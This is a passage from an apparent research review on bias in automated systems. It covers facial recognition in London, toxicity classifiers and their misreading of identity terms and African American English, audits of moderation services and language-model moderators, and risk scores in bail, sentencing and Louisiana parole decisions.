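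University of Essex researchers observed six of the early London trials, in Soho, Romford and Stratford, and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). The Metropolitan Police had commissioned the review but criticised its findings.

The 81% error rate from those trials and the recent 0.5% rate are both percentages of alerts, so a change of denominator doesn't explain the improvement. Better software may not fully explain it either, because the rate also depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras. If only a tenth as many had passed in 2024–25, the same ten false alerts would have been about 5% of all alerts.

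Even accurate alerts can lead to unequal policing. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, London Assembly member Garbett (2026) argues that police use the cameras disproportionately against Black people and other ethnic minorities, and mainly to make arrests for theft. Garbett also objects to including children on watchlists. Checking for unequal policing requires data on where police place the cameras and whom they put on the lists. Essex Police does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists, on the grounds that it chooses people using only crime data and intelligence.

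## Controlled tests of toxicity classifiers

Researchers test toxicity classifiers against annotators' opinions because, unlike in face recognition, there are no right answers to check against. The classifiers have usually learned from the same kind of opinions. Researchers have traced the classifiers' unequal errors both to the mix of posts developers collected and to the people who labelled them.

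### When the name of a group counts as abuse

Jigsaw's early classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. A model that labelled every comment containing the word as toxic would therefore be right more often than not on those comments.

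To measure the effect, the researchers wrote sentence templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled the gaps with about 50 words for different groups. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Sentences from the same template differ only in the identity term, so any difference in their scores comes from that term. The false positive rate varied widely between terms.

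*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. BERT, a more advanced language model that can take account of the surrounding words, still gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to their context, according to research summarised in *SS-BERT* (2021).

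Because these tests concern the subject of a comment rather than its author, they show harm to gay people only if we assume, reasonably, that gay people mention being gay more often than others do.

### When annotators misread a dialect

A classifier can also penalise the way a group speaks. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. The two sentences mean the same thing in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans, and AAE speakers do not consider the second one toxic.

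Sap and colleagues examined two collections of about 25,000 and about 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for abuse. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had learned which words were typical of areas with different racial makeups. In both collections, the more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it offensive or abusive.

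The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26% of inoffensive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. When the researchers ran the classifiers on tweets from people who had reported their own race, tweets by Black authors were about 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive as tweets by white authors.

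These false positive rates may understate the problem because they measure errors against the crowdworkers' labels. The first classifier matched those labels on about 94% of AAE tweets but had a 46% false positive rate, which is possible only if annotators had marked at least 87% of the AAE tweets as offensive. When an annotator had mislabeled a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that repeated the mistake was counted as correct.

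Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets and ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language was strongly typical of either Black or white Americans. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers more often put Black-aligned tweets than white-aligned tweets in an abusive or otherwise undesirable category. One classifier labelled 17% of Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned tweets.

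Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so Davidson and colleagues could compare how often each group's tweets were flagged, but not how often the classifiers were wrong. Part of the gap in flagging rates could reflect real differences in vocabulary, so they also compared tweets containing the same word. Most gaps narrowed and a few reversed, but others persisted. Among tweets containing the b-word, one classifier labelled 7.4% of Black-aligned and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

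The way researchers collect tweets can add to the bias. Many search for tweets that contain offensive keywords, some of which are common in everyday AAE, so the dialect is over-represented in the data that annotators see.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge AAE tweets differently if they knew the dialect. They collected five judgments on each of 1,351 tweets from each of three groups of online workers. One group saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet with its likely dialect, and the third saw the tweet with its author's likely race.

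Workers in the first group judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.1% for workers told the dialect and 30.1% for workers told the race. Only information about race made a significant difference to whether workers said the tweet offended them personally.

The experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know, but it does not show which labels are right. The instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, which steered annotators toward a milder answer. About three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

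### Measures that do not depend on a threshold

Websites set different thresholds, so Jigsaw's researchers wanted to measure bias in the scores themselves. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, adapted the AUC, which for toxicity is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. They calculate it in three ways for each group:

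- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention the group. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell them apart.
- Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not. A low value warns of false negatives.

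Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Do not mention gay people | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.85 |

The subgroup AUC is 1, because both toxic comments about gay people score higher than both harmless ones. The BNSP AUC is also 1. But the BPSN AUC is 0.75, because in one of its four pairs a harmless comment about gay people scores higher (0.70) than a toxic comment about something else (0.60). The classifier can detect abuse of gay people, but it scores harmless comments about them too high.

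The three AUCs do not show how many people a website will wrongly censor, because they are the same whatever threshold the site uses. At a threshold of 0.40, it would flag both harmless comments about gay people and neither of the other harmless comments. At 0.55, it would flag one of the two comments about gay people. At 0.75, it would flag neither, but it would miss the toxic comment that scored 0.60.

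The harm also depends on how the website uses the score. Dixon and colleagues describe a site where moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. Harmless comments containing "gay" might then appear sooner than others, and people who wrote about something else would wait longer.

All three measures also depend on the labels being right, as Borkan and colleagues acknowledge, so a classifier that reproduced the annotators' labels exactly, mistakes included, would have a perfect AUC.

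### Repairs to the training data

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance around identity terms by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which are almost never toxic. They added enough passages containing each affected term to bring its share of toxic examples into line with the rest of the data. The differences in false positive rates between terms fell by 29% in total, and overall accuracy barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

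Jigsaw used this method in Perspective, and Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of its toxicity model with the sixth. On the template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual".

There was less progress on real comments. Crowdworkers labeled 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, and 450,000 of those for the groups they mentioned. Scores improved for most groups in comments shorter than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most examples, but changed little across comments of all lengths. Even in short comments, scores did not improve for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no examples.

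In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) gave some existing training examples more weight instead of adding new ones. They report less bias without a significant loss of accuracy. The method still needs a list of identity terms, so it offers no obvious help with ordinary phrases in a dialect.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training to reduce dialect bias. Developers train a second model to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation, and train the classifier to make that prediction fail. The method substantially reduced the false positive rate for African American English and had little effect on hate speech detection. The result is promising but hard to judge with biased labels, because a classifier that stops repeating the annotators' mistakes will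 appear less accurate.

In one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested, annotators had separate labels for hate speech and for language that is merely offensive. Among tweets containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", the classifier trained on this dataset labelled 58% of Black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. It labelled another 42% and 35%, respectively, as offensive, so a platform that removed both categories would delete almost every tweet containing the word from both groups.

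### Choosing different annotators

Crowdworkers may misread a group's language, but recruiting annotators who know it better does not always remove racial disparities in a classifier's output. Davidson and colleagues trained one classifier on a dataset with labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, and it still labelled Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%).

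Activists do not always belong to the group whose speech they judge. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. The annotators judged 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of those groups have reclaimed and use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship.

The annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. In interviews, they connected their judgments to their own experiences with the words. The sample was small and came from professional networks in AI, so it cannot represent whole communities. But the disagreement shows that sharing an identity with the people a slur targets does not guarantee reliable labels.

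Chance and colleagues also asked the annotators whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For the n-word and the f-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' answers about authors outside the group.

### Audits of commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using more than 5 million queries. The table compares results on two of their four datasets. One contains long comments with mostly explicit hate speech, and the other, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, focuses on stereotypes and implied hate. Half the examples in each are hateful.

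| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Implied: harmless posts flagged | Implied: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

All five missed more of the implied hate. One example from a third dataset, ToxiGen, links a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a race. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Amazon missed fewer, 52%, but its AUC was lower, at 0.79 against Perspective's 0.83. Perspective's scores separated hateful from harmless statements fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of the abuse.

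The audit also found that identity terms still raised toxicity scores, six years after Jigsaw's researchers described the problem. When Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues replaced a majority group's name with a minority's in otherwise identical sentences, most minority names increased the score. The word "gay" increased it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased in this test. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people toxic, although only half of them were.

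Two of the researchers read a sample of about 2,000 errors to find out what kinds of posts the services misjudged. Depending on the service, 6% to 9% of the false positives were counter-speech, in which someone challenges hate, often repeating it to do so, and up to 10% were reclaimed slurs. Implied hate made up 19% to 28% of the false negatives. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they do not measure how often a service wrongly flags counter-speech.

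The sample also shows that the labels are uncertain. The researchers thought that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the supposedly missed hate was not. They were unsure about many other cases.

### Language models as moderators

Website operators are now replacing classifiers with large language models. The support page *Discourse Google Perspective API* directs users of the forum software Discourse who ask about Perspective to a language-model feature that each community can adapt. An operator writes the policy in plain language, and the model applies it to each post. In principle, the policy could allow reclaimed slurs and counter-speech.

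*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this on the same 300 posts. It compared four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with four moderation systems, including OpenAI's current moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard 3. Perspective served as a baseline. The general-purpose models had to decide whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory and explain why. For systems that return only a safety verdict, the researchers counted "unsafe" as "derogatory".

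No system reliably matched the annotators' judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general-purpose models. Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt could use these definitions, which changed their explanations more than their decisions.

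The comparison holds the models to a stricter standard than a moderator could often meet, because the annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which a moderator often cannot know. The annotators also agreed least about the n-word, which may explain some of the models' poor results on it. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

Chance and Chang did not test counter-speech or coded abuse. The 2024 audit covers both, but it predates the current generation of language models, so its results are weak evidence on whether today's models still miss abuse that contains no slur.

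Written policies also create a new problem for auditors. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that whoever writes the prompt defines toxicity, and that operators rarely keep careful records of changes to the definition. Two websites could therefore use the same model and remove very different posts.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and will not help users move to another service. Perspective is still running, but after 31 December nobody will be able to repeat these tests on it.

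These tests were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a full record of changes. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The scores that Sap and colleagues published in 2019 may therefore have been out of date long before the closure was announced.

Some of Perspective's errors may outlast it in language models, because Google and DeepMind used it to remove toxic text from their models' training data. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues argue that this also removed a disproportionate amount of harmless AAE and writing about LGBTQIA+ people, leaving the models worse at understanding both. Researchers then often used Perspective to test the same models for toxicity, which cannot reveal what the filter wrongly removed.

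Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines. With the scores alone, researchers can still measure how much higher Perspective rated African American English (AAE) for toxicity, but not whether the annotators, their instructions or the posts they labeled caused the difference.

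## What judges and parole boards do with risk scores

A risk score affects a defendant only if someone acts on it. The Broward County records show how often COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants, but not whether judges jailed anyone because of its scores. To find that out, researchers need to know what judges would have decided without the score. Some have compared decisions before and after a state introduced risk scores, and a team in Wisconsin randomly chose which cases came with a score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

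### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version used from March 2011, which had 12 questions worth up to 24 points. A defendant charged while another case was pending received seven points, and one without a verified local address for the past year received two. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high, and judges saw the risk level but not the score.

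In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature told judges to consider defendants' risk bands and recommended that they set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. About 90% of cases were in those two bands, but before the law judges had released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. Defendants who cannot pay bail stay in jail. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

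Megan Stevenson (2018) studied the law's effects. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the news site that judges were returning to their previous habits. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them.

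In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the same law to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. The formula did not change in June 2011, so a defendant with 13 points was moderate risk both before and after. Only the advice to the judge was new, and it did not apply to a defendant with 14 points. Albright compared how decisions changed on either side of the cutoff between 13 and 14 points, and across each entire risk band.

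Lenient decisions increased by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, or 16 percentage points from a base of 32%. Across all cases the increase was about 14 points, close to Stevenson's figure. Some of the increase may have come from judges who had ignored the risk bands until the law required them to look at them. Albright estimated that judges were already using the bands in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, and whose low risk must have been obvious without a score.

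Albright's explanation is that, after June 2011, the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if a defendant they released committed a crime. Everyone can see that kind of mistake, but nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

Kentucky judges could set money bail even when the risk score led to a recommendation against it. Albright found in a 2019 paper, also described in The Intercept, that judges overrode this lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate rating. A recommendation that reduces money bail for both groups can still widen the gap between them. The finding does not establish why the judges did this. They knew details of each case that the score left out, and those details may have differed between Black and white defendants with the same rating.

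### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people convicted of felonies out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac could detect no fall in incarceration and no improvement in public safety.

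They attribute this to judges having aims other than preventing crime. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score, but many judges see it as a reason for mercy. Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Race also predicted when judges departed from the tool's advice, but Black defendants received longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group, though the correlation cannot prove it.

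Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to older ones, a drawback that *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) emphasises. The judges' discretion therefore cancelled much of the expected reduction in imprisonment, but it also protected young defendants from relatively longer sentences.

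The simulation assumes that people who went to prison would otherwise have reoffended at the same rate as people with the same score who were not imprisoned. If judges imprisoned some people for good reasons that the score did not reflect, full compliance would have led to more reoffending than the simulation suggests.

The score's influence declined over time in Virginia, as it did in Kentucky. *Judging Risk*, which combines sentencing data with a survey of judges, reports that individual judges varied widely in how they used the score and were divided in their opinions of it. These results are evidence against the common fear that judges will defer to a computer more as they get used to it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a recidivism tool, criticizes many researchers for assuming such deference without evidence.

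### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in court. Comparing decisions before and after a reform always leaves some doubt about what else changed, and randomising avoids this problem. Soon after an arrest in the county, an official called a commissioner decides whether the person can leave on a signature bond, which requires no money, or must deposit cash bail. The county was worried about racial disparities, among other things, and wanted to know whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment would help.

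*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the scores and a recommendation in a randomly selected half of hearings, and received neither in the other half. The researchers then followed up for two years.

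The scores moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score and 58% when the commissioner could not. Most of the people this affected had to pay $500 or less. But the scores did not significantly change any outcome the county had hoped to improve. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

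Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. First, the score did not separate people well in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores for missing court missed it at similar rates. Second, bail seems to have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect prediction could not have prevented much crime.

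### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020), the first analysis of the trial, used preliminary data and also found little overall effect. It found weak evidence that the score might spare women unnecessarily harsh decisions while making judges stricter with men rated as risky. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial, to examine whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate and whether the score alone would have done better.

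A decision is accurate here if it gives a signature bond to someone who would stay out of trouble on one, and cash bail to someone who would not. But nobody knows how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every study that compares judges with algorithms.

Random assignment partly solves this problem. Both halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Researchers can observe whether the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people when shown the score. If so, the judge must be imposing cash bail on fewer of them, by the same amount. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in errors between the two halves without knowing the total number of errors in either.

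The table compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 54% | 57% |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 16% | 18% |
| Signature bond, though the tool recommended cash bail | 21% | 17% |
| Cash bail, though the tool recommended a signature bond | 9% | 7% |
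| Agreement with the tool | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail in total | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the tool by only about 6 points, because the judge already agreed with it in most cases. The total share of people given cash bail hardly changed, which may help explain why the number of days in jail did not fall. The judge's accuracy did not change significantly either, for white or non-white people or for men or women, so this analysis did not support the early hint of a difference between the sexes.

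A judge made the final decision in every case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate a range for how the tool would have performed alone. Following all its recommendations would have meant cash bail for 36% of people, compared with 25% under the judge alone. The tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge, especially on non-white arrestees. Its overall error rate for them was also significantly higher than the judge's on both new crimes and new violent crimes. The Public Safety Assessment does not use race, but replacing the judge with it in this county would have been harsher on non-white people.

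This result depends partly on how strict the county's table of recommendations was. A more lenient table would have produced fewer unnecessary bail decisions and more missed risks. The result also depends on how bad each mistake is considered to be. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail decision counted as at least 1.6 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For violent crime, it favoured the judge even if an unnecessary cash bail decision counted as only about a third as bad as a violent offence.

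Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices were also harsher than the judge's in every group.

The trial's design could hide an effect because the same officials handled cases with and without scores. They may have learned which kinds of people score highly and applied that knowledge when they saw no score. The researchers looked only at first arrests to reduce this risk, and an earlier check found no sign of it.

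### Experiments with hypothetical decisions

In laboratory studies, people read descriptions of defendants, and researchers compare the predictions they make with and without an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen (2019) found that the advice made lay people more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm. It also lowered their false positive rates for both Black and white defendants. However, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reports that the effect of the advice differed by race for high-risk defendants. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

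Participants in these experiments don't have to answer for wrong predictions, and they see only a short list of facts. A judge also sees police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court. The volunteers who matched COMPAS's accuracy in Dressel and Farid's experiment also learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which no judge does. In studies without that feedback, people were considerably less accurate.

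Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) surveyed judges to see how a risk assessment affects the fairness of sentences for relatively poor defendants. Albright cites their work as evidence that decision-makers may respond to the same algorithm differently depending on a person's socioeconomic status. If so, a score with equal error rates for rich and poor could still lead to unequal sentences. The survey records what judges say they would do, rather than their decisions in real cases.

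### The case for the algorithm

The strongest evidence that algorithms could improve bail decisions comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine learning model on past bail cases, used it to rank defendants by risk, and estimated what would have happened if judges had jailed people in that order.

They dealt with the selective labels problem by using the fact that some judges were much stricter than others. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, so the extra people a strict judge jailed should resemble people a lenient judge released, and the researchers could see what the released people did. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions. They chose bail cases because judges in those cases must by law consider only a defendant's risk before trial, whereas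 sentencing judges also weigh punishment and deterrence.

In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as before, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Crime here mostly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

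Field results have not matched these numbers, for several reasons. The simulation replaces the judge with an algorithm. Real courts give the algorithm's recommendation to a judge, and judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County often rejected it. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also used a model that combines many decision trees, while the Public Safety Assessment only adds up points. Finally, defendants jailed in the simulation cannot miss court or commit a crime outside. In Dane County, the choice was between two kinds of bail, and many people went free under either.

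Later work on the same data also suggests more caution about replacing judges entirely. Rambachan (2024) made weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Using an algorithm in the cases where judges made those mistakes improved on their decisions, but when it was used in every case, the results were ambiguous and depended on how much weight society gives each kind of error.

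Some judges also have good reasons to override a score. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found a minority who did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges more often jailed people with an address in another state, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would prevent such mistakes, but it would also stop the better judges from using what they know.

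The wider field evidence is somewhat more favourable to risk tools than the Dane County trial. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found lower odds of incarceration where courts or agencies used the tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That ratio would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools had unequal effects by race or ethnicity, but they also said that good studies were scarce.

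### Lawyers who did not use a prediction

Sometimes advice has no effect because people never look at it. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders new software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

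Interviews suggested some reasons. Lawyers were reluctant to change their routines for a benefit they doubted. Some distrusted software that lacked information they had, even though it was more accurate without that information. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced their trust. Because the tool forecast judges' decisions rather than reoffending, and its users were defence lawyers, the experiment is only indirect evidence about judges. But it shows that accuracy and stated enthusiasm are poor guides to whether people in a courthouse will use a prediction.

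### Louisiana makes the score binding

A Louisiana law that took effect in August 2024 bars prisoners from asking the parole board for early release unless a tool called TIGER rates them low risk. In reporting by ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News, seven criminal justice experts said that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population. About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole.

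State officials and researchers at Louisiana State University developed TIGER about a decade ago, originally to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend so that prisons could offer them counselling, therapy and job training. The parole board began using the scores in 2018, but only as one consideration among several.

Most of the inputs are facts about a prisoner's past, such as the offence, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. None of them reflects what the person has done in prison to change. PATTERN, the federal tool, does subtract some points for completed programmes.

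The cases of two prisoners with moderate risk scores and similar records show what the law changed. Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, went before the board in 2021. His warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had a parole hearing scheduled for September 2024. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before the hearing, officials wrote to him that his moderate score made him ineligible.

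The number of people paroled fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. Legislators also required a unanimous vote of the board and a longer clean disciplinary record, so TIGER is not the only cause of the drop. Between August and mid-December, the state cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score, or about 16 a month. The board would have refused some of those prisoners anyway, but the count also leaves out people who never got a hearing date.

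State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the law, argued that it would help the board reach deserving prisoners sooner by removing unrealistic applications. The board's reports do not support the idea that it was overwhelmed, since it heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016.

Critics expect the rule to affect Black people more, as they make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners. Stevenson told ProPublica that Black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but that police arrest more Black people because they patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. Counting drug convictions would therefore raise Black prisoners' scores for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. She also said that counting work history favours people who grew up where there were jobs. These arguments are based on the tool's inputs, and testing them would require data on the share of Black and white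 prisoners in each risk band and how often people in each band reoffend after release.

In Kentucky and Virginia, judges' discretion was a source of racial disparity, and a binding score removes that source. But it also prevents the parole board from correcting an unfair score, which the board had the power to do in Allen's case. Several legal scholars say Louisiana's law may also be unconstitutional, because the US Constitution forbids states from increasing a sentence retroactively. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence, and that Louisiana appears to have taken it away from people who cannot regain it through good behaviour.

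## Whose posts platforms remove

Platforms can let software delete a post without human review, whereas judges see a risk score and then make their own decision. Facebook began removing hate speech automatically in mid-2019. But many removals still start with a user's complaint or end with a human reviewer's decision, and all of them depend on what the platform's rules forbid. The software, the complaints, the reviewers or the rules could each explain why one group loses more posts than another, and outsiders rarely have the records to tell which.

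### Software, users, reviewers and rules

The neighbourhood network Nextdoor uses software to find posts that may break its rules, but neighbours also report posts, so either may have flagged a post that was removed. In a filing published by California's attorney general, Nextdoor says that most reports come from neighbours and that people review nearly all of them.

Human moderators have biases too. In a study of more than a hundred Reddit communities, Huang, Choi and Wan found that volunteer moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*.

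The causes also affect each other. Platforms train classifiers on reviewers' past decisions, so the software can learn the reviewers' mistakes. Even a classifier that applies a rule perfectly can remove more of one group's posts if the rule forbids something that group has more reason to say. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2024) note in *(In)visible moderation*, their research on Reddit and Twitch, that users can see little of this process, which makes bias hard to assess.

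### What users say they lost

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or their account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The researchers recruited extra racial minorities, LGBTQ people and conservatives. Overall, 29% said they had lost content and 12% said they had lost an account.

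The odds ratios in the table adjust for other characteristics, including age, income and education. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of a removal were twice as high.

| | Lost content | Odds ratio | Lost an account | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender / cisgender | 46% / 26% | 3.2 | 19% / 10% | 4.0 |
| Conservative / moderate | 34% / 25% | 1.8 | 21% / 10% | 2.9 |
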